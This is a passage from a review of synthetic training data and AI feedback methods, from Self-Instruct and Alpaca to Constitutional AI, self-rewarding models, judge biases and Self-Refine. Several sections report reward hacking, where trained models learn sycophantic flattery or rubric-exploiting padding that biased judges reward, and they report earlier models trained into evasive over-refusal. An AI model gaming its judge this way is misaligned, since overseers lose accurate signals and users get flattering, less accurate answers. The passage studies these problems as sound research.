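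The researchers also wrote 252 everyday requests, such as listing the pros and cons of a remote-working policy, and rated the answers themselves. On these requests, the model came within 5% of the same InstructGPT version, though OpenAI's two later versions did better.

### Why half-wrong data helped

GPT-3 without fine-tuning usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop when it had finished answering. This lowers its ROUGE-L score sharply. If the reference answer is the single word "positive" and the model writes "positive" followed by 30 more words, the score is 2/(1 + 31) = 0.06, or 6 out of 100. If the model learned only to stop after the first word, it would score 100 on the same question.

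A faulty example can teach a model what form an answer should take as well as a correct one can. An example that labels a cheerful review "negative" still shows that the task calls for one label and nothing more. Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that most of the faulty examples were in the right format or partly correct.

This also fits the way the gains levelled off. Ratings on the 252 everyday requests improved with more data but hardly changed after about 16,000 instructions, and on the language-processing tasks a few hundred instructions produced most of the gain. A model can learn what an answer looks like from relatively few examples. After that, more examples written by the same model help little, because GPT-3's examples don't contain knowledge that GPT-3 lacks.

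Better outputs still improved the results. Wang and colleagues kept the instructions and inputs but had the newest InstructGPT rewrite all the outputs. GPT-3 fine-tuned on these did 10% better in the human ratings. Because the improvement came from a stronger model, this variant was distillation.

The original method may also need a very large model. Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE-AF*, repeated it with open models of 7 and 13 billion weights, each of which wrote 15,000 instructions. On the same 119 tasks, the smaller LLaMA 2 model then scored 6.04, about as low as GPT-3 before any fine-tuning. Differences in the set-up may explain part of this. Roy and colleagues then added reinforcement learning with an automatic reward, based on a reward model and on measures such as naturalness and coherence. They report better results on 64% of the tasks, but the average rose only to 6.16.

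### Keeping human answers and writing the questions

The outputs were the weakest part of Self-Instruct's data, so one remedy was to use text written by people instead. The web is full of text that would make a good response to some request, such as recipes, advice and explanations, but the request is missing. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used a model to write the missing requests. The term "backtranslation" comes from machine translation, where researchers take good sentences in the target language and have a model produce the source sentences.

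Researchers at Meta fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA on 3,200 human-written pairs of instruction and response. One copy learned to write a response to an instruction, while the other learned the reverse, predicting an instruction x from a response y according to p(x | y). They ran this reversed model on 502,133 passages from web pages. Given a passage about removing wine stains, for example, it might write "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?"

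Many of the pairs were poor because the passage was badly written or the instruction did not fit it, so the first copy rated every pair on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the original LLaMA on the best pairs and the 3,200 human ones, had the improved model rate all the pairs again, and trained once more on the new selection. The final selection contained 41,821 pairs, about 8% of the total.

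Adding more pairs made the model better at following instructions only if the pairs had been selected this way. Performance then kept improving up to the full 41,821 pairs, well past the point where Self-Instruct had levelled off, perhaps because each added passage came from a different human writer, while Self-Instruct's added answers all came from GPT-3. The model's selection helped even though it was not especially precise. Used alone, the selected pairs were no better than the 3,200 human-written seed examples, and the large gains came from combining the two.

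The resulting model, Humpback, had 65 billion weights. GPT-4 rated its answers above those of text-davinci-003, the newest InstructGPT in Wang's comparison, in 83.7% of cases. The best comparable LLaMA model trained without a stronger model's output scored 71.8%. Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4's judgments. A version of Humpback based on LLaMA 2 scored 87.9%, while Meta's chat version of LLaMA 2, trained on 1.4 million human annotations, scored 92.7%.

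It is less clear that Humpback contained more knowledge than LLaMA. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, the 65-billion-weight LLaMA scored 54.8% and the Humpback model trained from it scored 59.0% when the prompt contained no worked examples. But LLaMA scored 63.4% when the prompt contained five examples. On one test of everyday physical reasoning, Humpback scored lower than LLaMA.

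### Alpaca: taking the answers from a stronger model

The other remedy, which Wang and colleagues had tried at the end, was much easier. In March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford applied a simplified form of Self-Instruct in *Alpaca*. They used the same 175 seed tasks, but text-davinci-003 wrote both the new instructions and the answers. The 52,000 examples cost less than $500. Fine-tuning a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100.

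Alpaca's training data came from the Self-Instruct recipe, and people often described the model as a product of self-instruction. But in Self-Instruct, GPT-3 learned from its own output, whereas Alpaca was distilled from a model that OpenAI had trained at great expense with human demonstrations and ratings.

The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of its teacher, text-davinci-003, without knowing which model had written which. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89. With 179 comparisons, the result is compatible with any true win rate for Alpaca between about 43% and 58%. The judges were also rating mostly short texts for general quality. Taori and colleagues warned that the evaluation was limited. They found that Alpaca hallucinated often, even compared with text-davinci-003, such as when it named Dar es Salaam instead of Dodoma as the capital of Tanzania.

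Alpaca was restricted to academic research because of LLaMA's licence, OpenAI's terms of use and its lack of adequate safety measures. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), the team shut down the public demonstration on 21 March, about a week after the announcement, and cited hosting costs and inadequate content filters. The data and code stayed online.

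Researchers continued to turn Alpaca's instructions into harder ones, usually with the strongest model available. Hui, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested this practice in *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers*. They had Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights rewrite existing tasks to make them harder, then had a third, strong model answer all the rewritten tasks. A Llama model fine-tuned on the smaller model's tasks scored 67.1% on GSM8K and 13.1% on MATH, compared with 64.2% and 11.3% for the larger model's tasks. It did slightly worse on HumanEval.

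Hui and colleagues found that the larger model gave its top choice of token a higher probability, so its tasks varied less. Harder tasks helped only up to a point, however. After three rounds of rewriting, a grading model classed nearly 70% of the small model's general instructions as "very hard", and models trained on them got worse at following instructions and writing programs. The results suggest that variety matters more than model strength for inventing tasks. The experiment did not test whether this also holds for answering them, because the same strong model wrote all the answers.

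### Did the imitators learn more than style?

By May 2023 there were many models like Alpaca, and some developers reported that their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by building their own imitation models. They collected ChatGPT's answers from public sources: about 50,000 conversations that users shared on a website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 from chat servers. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on different amounts of this data.

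In blind comparisons on 255 prompts, paid raters judged about 70% of the best imitator's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. Adding more training data soon stopped improving the ratings, and scores on tests of factual knowledge, programming and general subjects stayed flat or fell as data was added. Using a larger base model did improve the results.

The raters had apparently been swayed by the form of the answers. When ChatGPT wrote a list, the original LLaMA also did so in 13% of cases, and the most heavily trained imitator in 81%. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When the researchers asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, the imitator gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was completely wrong. The raters, who were not experts and had little time, could easily miss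 such errors.

A second experiment makes the paper's argument more precise. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions with answers, modelled on ten examples from Natural Questions, a test made of real search queries. They fine-tuned LLaMA on these alone. The scores on Natural Questions were:

| Training data | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | LLaMA, 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
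| None beyond pre-training | 17 | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. Narrow imitation closed most of the larger model's gap with ChatGPT, while broad imitation widened it. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that copying one skill is feasible, but copying everything ChatGPT could do would take an enormous and far more varied dataset.

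The table may overstate both the harm of general conversations and the knowledge that the targeted questions added, because the test accepts only an exact match with a short reference answer. A model that has learned to reply in conversational paragraphs can lose points for facts it still knows, and the researchers suspect that this style explains the declines. Practice with answers of a few words can also raise a model's score without teaching it any facts.

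They also discuss a possible danger of learning from a better-informed teacher. Suppose LLaMA's pre-training data did not include the name of the actor who plays the medical examiner in the series *Hawaii Five-0*. Fine-tuning on the correct name, Masi Oka, may mainly teach the model to answer such questions with a plausible name, whether or not it knows the right one. By this argument, Self-Instruct had one advantage over Alpaca, because it trained GPT-3 on GPT-3's own answers, which were often wrong but did not rely on facts the model lacked.

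The criticism applies to distillation that trains small, weak student models on a modest amount of general conversation. Gudibande and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning with ChatGPT as the judge, for example. Their criticism is also compatible with the success of the small PaLM model that multiplied its GSM8K score by training on a larger model's solutions, because those solutions taught one skill in depth, as the 6,000 questions did. The imitation models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text, a stylistic change that users have reason to want.

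### phi-1 and the synthetic textbook

If a few thousand examples mainly teach a model to use what it learned in pre-training, the obvious next step was to have a model write the pre-training text too. In *Textbooks Are All You Need*, Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) at Microsoft did this for a narrow subject, short Python programs. Their model, phi-1, had only 1.3 billion weights. They believed that ordinary code from the internet was poor training material, since much of it consists of settings and fragments that make no sense outside a larger project.

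They prepared three sets of training text:

- About 6 billion tokens of real code and programming discussions. GPT-4 rated the educational value of some 100,000 files, and a small classifier learned from these ratings to pick the best of 35 million.
- Less than 1 billion tokens of textbooks by GPT-3.5, in which explanations alternate with short programs. One passage defines a singular matrix and then shows a function that tests for one.
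- About 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions, also by GPT-3.5. Each exercise describes a function in words, and the solution is the finished function.

The main difficulty was getting varied text. A model prompted a thousand times for a coding textbook produces roughly the same book each time, because it keeps generating the most probable topics and examples. Gunasekar and colleagues therefore varied the topic and audience of the textbooks and constrained the function names in the exercises. They did not publish the full procedure, for commercial reasons.

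phi-1 trained on the first two sets for about eight passes and then on the exercises. It solved 50.6% of the HumanEval problems at the first attempt. StarCoder, with 12 times as many weights and more than 100 times as much training text, solved 33.6%, or 40.8% with a special prompt. Even GPT-3.5, which had written the exercises with what the researchers call a high error rate, had a reported score of only 47%.

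The textbooks contributed less than the title suggests. In a smaller model with 350 million weights, selecting the good files raised the HumanEval score from 12.2% to 17.7%, and adding the textbooks raised it to 20.1%. The exercises had a much larger effect, raising phi-1's score from 29% to 50.6%, although they made up less than 3% of the text. phi-1 also became better at using program libraries that did not appear in the exercises, so training on them presumably brought out knowledge from the earlier training stage, much as fine-tuning did for GPT-3.

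Like the exercises, HumanEval problems describe a function in words and ask for the code. GPT-3.5 could well have been trained on these problems, or similar ones, and reproduced them in its exercises. Gunasekar and colleagues checked for this in three ways. They searched for shared runs of 13 words and found four HumanEval problems that overlapped with an exercise, all by coincidence. A separate team wrote 50 unusual problems without seeing the training data, and GPT-4 graded the model's solutions. Finally, the researchers deleted every exercise that resembled a HumanEval problem in meaning or code structure and retrained the model.

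Retraining gives the strongest evidence. Even after they had deleted 40% of the exercises, phi-1 solved 45.1% of HumanEval, still more than StarCoder. The researchers also divided the problems by whether the original exercises contained a close match. With the narrowest definition of a match, which removed about 5% of the exercises, the results were:

| HumanEval problems | phi-1 | phi-1 retrained without the matches | StarCoder with special prompt |
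|---|---|---|---|
| 71 with a close match | 81.7% | 74.6% | 57.7% |
| 93 without one | 26.9% | 32.3% | 29.0% |
| All 164 | 50.6% | 50.6% | 41.5% |

Copying can't explain most of phi-1's score, because it solved nearly as many of the matched problems when it was trained without the matches. But its lead over StarCoder comes almost entirely from problems like those GPT-3.5 tended to write. On the others, the two models were about equal. Gunasekar and colleagues describe phi-1's score on the 50 new problems as significantly higher than StarCoder's, but the figures are 52% and 51%, a far smaller gap than on HumanEval. Matching a model 12 times its size was still remarkable. These results suggest that phi-1 had become very good at textbook exercises and about as good as StarCoder at other short programs. It also made mistakes easily when a request contained grammatical errors.

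Its successor, phi-1.5, extended the method to common sense and general knowledge. *Textbooks Are All You Need II* (2023) compares three versions of the model. The version trained only on filtered web data solved 17.2% of the HumanEval problems, the version trained without that data solved 34.1%, and the version trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data solved 41.4%. This last version also did best on GSM8K, so adding human text from the web improved the model even in the research that did most to promote synthetic textbooks.

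### Rewritten web pages in pre-training

By 2026, developers routinely included synthetic text in pre-training data. Most often they used rewritten web pages, like those in the experiment by Roberts and colleagues, and less often new textbooks like phi-1's. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) mention Nemotron-CC, a dataset for which a team rephrased two trillion tokens, and several recent models that used hundreds of billions of synthetic tokens.

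The largest comparison of the two forms is by Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion weights on ordinary web text, rewritten web text, newly written textbooks, or mixtures. They measured how well each model predicted human text that it had not seen. For a given mixture and model size, the loss followed the curve

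loss = B / D^β + E,

where D is the number of training tokens, E is the loss that remains however much text one adds, and B and β describe how quickly the model approaches it. The curves, fitted on runs of up to 100 billion tokens, predicted the loss at 200 billion to within half a percent.

Rewritten text alone was no better than web text. The five- to tenfold speed-up came only when rewritten text made up about a third of a mixture with web text, and only with large amounts of training data. Textbooks alone were clearly worse than web text. A mixture with 33% textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, while one with 67% stayed behind it.

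This result need not contradict phi-1's, because the two groups measured different things. phi-1 was tested on writing short Python functions, and its training text consisted of little else. Kang and colleagues tested prediction across 14 kinds of English text and Wikipedia articles, where a model does worse if its training text lacks common words and subjects. A rewritten page keeps much of what its human author put there, whereas a textbook written from a few keywords contains only what the writing model comes up with. Kang and colleagues also note that the developers of a later Phi model acknowledged weak factual grounding and a higher risk of hallucination as drawbacks of synthetic text.

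Niklaus and colleagues compared ways of rewriting. They took web pages that a classifier had rated as educational and had a model with 1 billion weights rewrite them in various formats. Then they trained new models on half original and half rewritten text, 21 billion tokens in all, and averaged their scores on 12 tests:

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The educational pages alone | 11.82 |
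| With rewrites in the style of Wikipedia | 13.14 |
| DCLM, the best ordinary web collection | 13.77 |
| With rewrites as tutorials | 14.30 |
| With rewrites as lists of questions and answers | 14.45 |
| With rewrites as tables | 14.83 |
| With rewrites as mathematical problems | 15.31 |

Tidier prose helped, but less than choosing a better web collection. Formats that reorganise the content helped more. The tests include school mathematics and questions about tables, so the two leading formats may have done better partly because they gave the model practice on similar material.

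A larger rewriting model brought almost no benefit. The score was 14.76 with a rewriting model of 27 billion weights, lower than with one of 1 billion. The small model was good enough even for a student with 6.2 billion weights, which scored 16.85 with the small model's rewrites and 17.06 with those of a model 12 times as large. Kang and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain from writers above about 8 billion weights. This is very different from Alpaca, which depended on the strength of its teacher. A student can learn from a rewriting model much smaller than itself because the knowledge comes from the page being rewritten.

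Rewriting also loses material. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), documents rewritten as encyclopaedia articles averaged 708 tokens, compared with 1,243 for a typical document in the web collection. This may be one reason the originals remain useful in the training mixture.

The loss may matter less when the original text is poor. *From Data to Device* (2026) describes a German model with 2.7 billion weights, whose developers had 84 billion tokens of web text that a classifier had rated as weak. They had a model rewrite this text as textbooks for experts, textbooks for children or blog posts, which left 73 billion tokens. A model trained only on the rewrites did about as well as models trained on pages with better ratings. For languages with less web text than English, rewriting could let developers use a lot of text they would otherwise discard.

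The evidence is weakest for the largest models. Kang and colleagues extended their curves to models of up to 400 billion weights, over 100 times larger than any they had trained, while keeping the amount of text at 50 billion tokens. They predict that large models will do worse when trained on rewritten text alone than on web text, and that synthetic text will start to hurt large models at a smaller share of the training data than it does small ones.

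## Can a model's judgement of its own answers replace human ratings in training?

Even when a model can write instructions and answers in bulk, developers still need to know which of two plausible answers is better. They had relied on human raters for this, but from 2022 researchers gave more of the work to models. At first, the models only pointed out flaws to human raters. Later they compared answers themselves, and by January 2024 one model was grading its own answers and training on the grades.

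### Critiques that help people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, fine-tuned OpenAI models on human examples of summarising one aspect of a text and of criticising such summaries. One text is about a quiet king who does all the work himself, and only its last words show that he is Steve, a character in the video game Minecraft. A summary placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the matching critique was that the summary should mention the game.

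Human raters then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight critiques by the model to choose from. With the critiques, they listed about 50% more flaws. But raters might accept any criticism that sounds reasonable, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record the flaw. Raters found the planted flaw in 27% of cases without help and in 45% with it. The summary writers also checked the raters' criticisms and judged about the same share valid with help (71%) as without (73%).

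The critiques also lowered the ratings that a training process would use. Raters gave the model's own summaries an average of 5.6 out of 7 without the critiques and 4.9 with them. Training on the unaided ratings would have rewarded the model for flaws that the raters had missed.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether a model can describe the flaws it can recognise. They had it write two summaries and kept the one it rated less likely to be flawed. They then chose again using the model's written critiques, with people judging how serious each criticism was. Choosing by rating gave better summaries than choosing by critique, and the difference was no smaller in larger models. The models may therefore detect problems that they don't put into words, or they may just recognise the style of writers whose summaries often had flaws. On addition and multiple-choice reading questions, choosing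 by critique worked better.

### Constitutional AI: one request through both phases

Anthropic's method first used written critiques to prepare a model, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which needs only preferences between answers, without explanations.

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to make a model harmless without human ratings of harm. Their earlier models, trained on such ratings, often refused to discuss sensitive subjects because raters had rewarded evasive answers. For the new method, they wrote 16 short principles, the "constitution", for a model to apply. People can read these principles to see what the model is being trained to do, which nobody can work out from the combined effect of tens of thousands of ratings.

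The process starts from a model that has learned from human ratings to be helpful but not to be harmless. When a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommends an app for this. A program then adds an instruction to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer. The model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal. After another instruction to remove the harmful content, it writes a new answer that advises against hacking the wifi and warns of legal trouble.

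The program stores the request with the revised answer and leaves out the critique. It repeats the revision up to four times, each time with a randomly chosen principle. The researchers then fine-tune a pre-trained model on the revisions and on the helpful model's answers to ordinary requests.

The critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Large models did almost as well when the researchers asked for a revision without a critique, so the critique can't be the main reason for the improvement. The researchers kept it because it might make the model's reasoning easier to follow.

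In the reinforcement learning phase, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each request. For the wifi request, suppose answer A declines and suggests asking the neighbour for a guest password, while B declines with a long scolding. A feedback model receives the request, both answers and a principle, such as choosing what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to say. It must continue the text with "(A)" or "(B)". If it gives these probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, the program rescales them to 0.8 and 0.2 and stores q = 0.8 as the strength of the preference for A.

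These preferences train the reward model, which gives the answers scores r_A and r_B. With σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), its loss for the pair is

−q log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) log σ(r_B − r_A).

The loss is smallest when σ(r_A − r_B) = q. For q = 0.8, A's score should exceed B's by log 4 ≈ 1.39. For q = 1, no finite difference is large enough, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. This became a problem when the feedback model wrote a chain of thought first, because it then gave one option a probability close to 1. The researchers clamped these probabilities to between 0.4 and 0.6, which limits the difference in scores to about 0.41. Without this step, the trained model's answers became more extreme.

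The rest of training follows the standard procedure, using the wifi request and hundreds of thousands of others. The method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) because a model supplies the preferences.

Crowdworkers tested the result by talking to two models at once and choosing the better reply at each step. They found the model trained on AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human ratings of both helpfulness and harm, with little loss of helpfulness. A model fine-tuned only on revisions was more harmful than the one trained on human ratings.

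The comparison is somewhat biased towards the new method. Bai and colleagues told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were harmless. The raters whose choices trained the older model were given no such instruction, so it had learned to give evasive answers, which the new test penalised. Part of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions, which the researchers could also have given to human raters.

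The experiment replaced only the human ratings of harm, and a good deal of other human input remained. It started with a helpful model trained on human ratings, and people had made all 135,296 comparisons of helpfulness, about 43% of the reward model's training data. People had also written the principles, the sample critiques and 42,496 of the requests meant to provoke harmful answers.

### Google's direct comparison

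Anthropic had not tested human and AI preferences on equal terms. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, did so at Google. They trained one small PaLM 2 model on human preferences and another on the preferences of a much larger PaLM 2 model, and had people compare the results with each other and with the same small model before reinforcement learning. They also estimated what the win rates would have been if the answers had been equally long:

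| Comparison | Summaries | At equal length | Helpful dialogue | At equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI feedback against starting model | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human feedback against starting model | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI feedback against human feedback | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

In a third test, on dialogues that could lead to harmful answers, raters judged 88% of answers harmless when the model had been trained with AI feedback, 76% when it had been trained with human feedback and 64% before either kind of training. Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI preference judgement costs about 6 cents at GPT-4's prices, less than a tenth of the cost of a human one.

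For summaries, the large model's preferences matched human ones in 78% of cases, while human raters agree with each other in an estimated 73 to 77%. This comparison probably makes the model look better than it is, because the researchers left out pairs for which the human rater had no strong preference. The smallest model matched human preferences in only 63% of cases.

In these experiments the small model learned from a larger model's judgement, which resembles distillation. The researchers therefore also tried a judge of the same size, and people still preferred the trained model's summaries to the starting model's in 68% of cases. In the strictest test, on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were identical, and the judge scored answers directly from 1 to 10. The trained model won 66% of comparisons with the starting model. It had improved using only its own judgement, though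 its developers had already fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

AI feedback did as well as human feedback, even though its reward model for summaries predicted human preferences less accurately (74% against 79%). A possible explanation is that the two kinds of feedback contain different kinds of error. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy but not very biased, and AI feedback as biased but not very noisy. Consistent labels are easy to learn from, but the trained model will also learn any mistakes the judge makes consistently.

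### Self-rewarding models

Anthropic's and Google's reward models stayed fixed during reinforcement learning. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) used the same weights to generate answers and to judge them, so that the judge would improve along with the model.

The researchers first fine-tuned the version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading. A model had written the gradings, but the researchers kept only those that ranked answers in the same order as people had. This produced the first model, M₁. In each later round, the current model wrote four answers to every new request and gave each answer three grades out of 5. A program then paired the answer that had the highest average grade with the one that had the lowest.

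The model then trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It uses the same loss as above, with q = 1 for the better answer, but replaces the score r with

β log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)],

where p_old is the answer's probability at the start of the round, p_new is its current probability, and β is a constant. Training makes the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In a similar experiment that used only the best answers, as STaR does, self-training did not help.

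Yuan and colleagues trained three models, but only M₂ and M₃ learned from self-graded answers:

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length (M₁ = 1) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M₁ | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1.0 | 60.3% |
| M₂ | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1.4 | 59.3% |
| M₃ | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2.3 | 57.7% |

GPT-4 judged the comparisons in the second column, where M₃ won more often than an earlier version of GPT-4, which won 15.8%. The third column gives the share of answer pairs that each model ranked as people had. These figures support the paper's main claim, because the model became a better judge without any new examples of grading. But the gain over both rounds was only 3 points. Before training on the grading examples that agreed with human rankings, the model had reached 65.1%, so human judgement contributed far more than the two rounds of self-training did.

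The win rates are hard to interpret because the answers also grew longer, and GPT-4 may favour long answers, as the model did when grading its own. The researchers also compared answers to 50 requests without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred the later models. This makes it less likely that only GPT-4 would see an improvement, but people can also favour long answers. In Lee's study, correcting for length lowered the win rate of AI-trained summaries from 71% to 59%.

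The method did little to improve the model's mathematics. Yuan and colleagues thought this might be because their requests were mostly conversational. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge each step of a solution instead of only the whole answer.

### Position, length and self-preference

Some biases of model judges are easy to measure. A judge that picks the first of two answers, and picks the first again after they are swapped, is responding to their position. Google's smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times for 56% of pairs, while the largest did so for 18%. Lee and colleagues therefore showed the judge every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

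Length is harder to correct for because a longer answer may be better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) defines verbosity bias as favouring longer answers even when they are less clear or accurate. The bias persists in newer models. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that also process images and found them even more sensitive to padding than to position. According to *Judging the Judges* (2026), the bias also differs between model families, so a correction that works for one may fail for another.

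Researchers still disagree about whether models favour their own answers when acting as judges. The 2023 study had too little data to settle the question. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it preferred them, and that fine-tuning that changed this ability also changed the preference.

But a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On a reading test, a Llama model with 8 billion weights gave its own wrong answers an average of 33.5% of its vote and other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. Without that comparison, the 33.5% would look like a strong bias.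 Only about half of the earlier findings remained statistically significant with this control, though some large effects remained, such as 22.9 points for a Gemma model on general requests. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) studied ten judges and found no significant self-preference after accounting for the quality of the outputs.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reached the opposite result with medical questions. Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them, by between 0.3 and 2.9 places. Using scores instead of ranks can reverse the result. One judge scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did on a five-point scale, but still ranked them above 93.7% of the competition, presumably because it marked everything strictly.

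This dispute matters more for comparing different companies' models than for the training methods above. In Constitutional AI and self-rewarding training, one model writes all the answers being compared, so a judge's bias towards that model can't affect which answer it picks. The judge can still favour a familiar style, and training would then make that style more common.

### When a model learns to please its judge

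*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as

score = true quality + bias + random error,

and includes length and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, among the biases. Suppose an honest answer deserves 7 points and a flattering one 6, but the judge adds 2 points for flattery. The flattering answer then wins by 8 to 7, and each training step makes such answers more common. Random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but a bias always pushes in the same direction.

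Anthropic had already seen a similar problem in 2022, when too much training made its model overly harsh or led it to add stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative requests. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting some principles to discourage overreactions, a change that needed no new ratings.

*RubricArmor* (2026) reports that human ratings don't prevent such reward hacking either. This is a limited defence of AI feedback, since the method it replaces has the same problem.

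### Rubrics and model judges in 2025 and 2026

By 2026, developers and researchers often gave the judge a separate list of criteria, called a rubric, for each request. The judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. If three criteria carry 5, 3 and 2 points and an answer meets the first and last, its reward is 0.7. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces this method to Constitutional AI, which used the same principles for every request.

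A Qwen model with 7 billion weights was trained on medical and scientific questions, once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies then checked the judges' marks. In the medical run with the weak judge, all three rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria at the start of training and 65% at the end. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge's rate of accepting bad work, b in the earlier formula for verifiers, rose because the model learned to produce the kind of bad work that the judge accepted. A typical mistake was to credit an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion.

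A stronger judge solved only part of the problem. When given the rubric, the three leading models rated the medical model trained with the stronger judge above the original on 85.8% of requests, but without the rubric they rated the original higher on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. The rubrics may explain this, since about 90% of their weight rewarded answers for including something and hardly any penalised errors or padding. However, the evidence for this explanation is only correlational, and the final judgements also came from models.

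*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a partial remedy that takes little extra work. It ignores a random 30 to 50% of the criteria at each training step, which makes any one of them harder for the trained model to exploit. *RubricArmor* instead looks for defects in the rubrics and repairs them before training begins.

*Rubric Dropout* calls training with rubrics and model judges a standard method for tasks without checkable answers. DeepSeek, a prominent developer, also used models to judge helpfulness and safety in the final training of DeepSeek-R1, though this does not show how many human ratings went into those judges. Some of the human work has moved from rating answers to deciding what a good answer must contain. For example, physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a medical test that Mahmoud and colleagues used. However, models now generate many training rubrics too.

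Researchers are also looking for better ways to combine human and AI preferences. Lee and colleagues trained one reward model on both, and it did no better than one trained on human preferences alone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes newer work that combines many cheap but biased AI labels with a few careful human ones, and gives conditions under which the combination recovers what people prefer.

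## Can a model find and correct its own mistakes while answering?

In Constitutional AI, a model criticised and rewrote its answers so that developers could train on the rewrites. A model can also criticise and revise an answer before showing it to the user, without changing its weights. Several groups tried this in 2023 and reported large gains. In October of that year, researchers at Google DeepMind found that on reasoning problems, revision did not improve performance and sometimes worsened it when the model had only its own judgement to rely on.

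### Self-Refine: draft, comment, rewrite

The best-known method of this kind is *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, March 2023), which uses a single model for three tasks, each with its own prompt.

1. The model writes a draft.
2. It comments on the draft. Sample comments in the prompt show it how to name the passage that needs changing and suggest a specific change.
3. It rewrites the draft with the comments in view.

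The second and third steps repeat up to four times, or until the model suggests no more changes. Earlier drafts and comments stay in the prompt. For example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. It then comments that this is slow, suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, and writes a new version that needs only one line.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on seven tasks. These are GPT-4's scores:

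| Task | Measure | First draft | After Self-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in a dialogue | Preference | 25.4 | 74.6 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a text | Preference | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Inventing acronyms | Preference | 30.4 | 56.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Using 20 to 30 given concepts in a text | Concepts included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making programs faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
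| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |

Scores rose by an average of about 20 points across all models and tasks, but the preference scores exaggerate the improvement somewhat. In the dialogue task, judges preferred the revised reply to the original 74.6% of the time. The table shows a gain of 49 points because it subtracts the original replies' share of these comparisons from the revised replies' share. Revisions that made no difference would have won half the comparisons, so the result is about 25 points better than no effect.

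In mathematics, no model gained more than 0.2 points. GPT-4 had little room to improve, but GPT-3.5 had more room and stayed at 64.1%. Self-correction helped so little because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. When an outside source identified the wrong answers, the gain exceeded 5 points.

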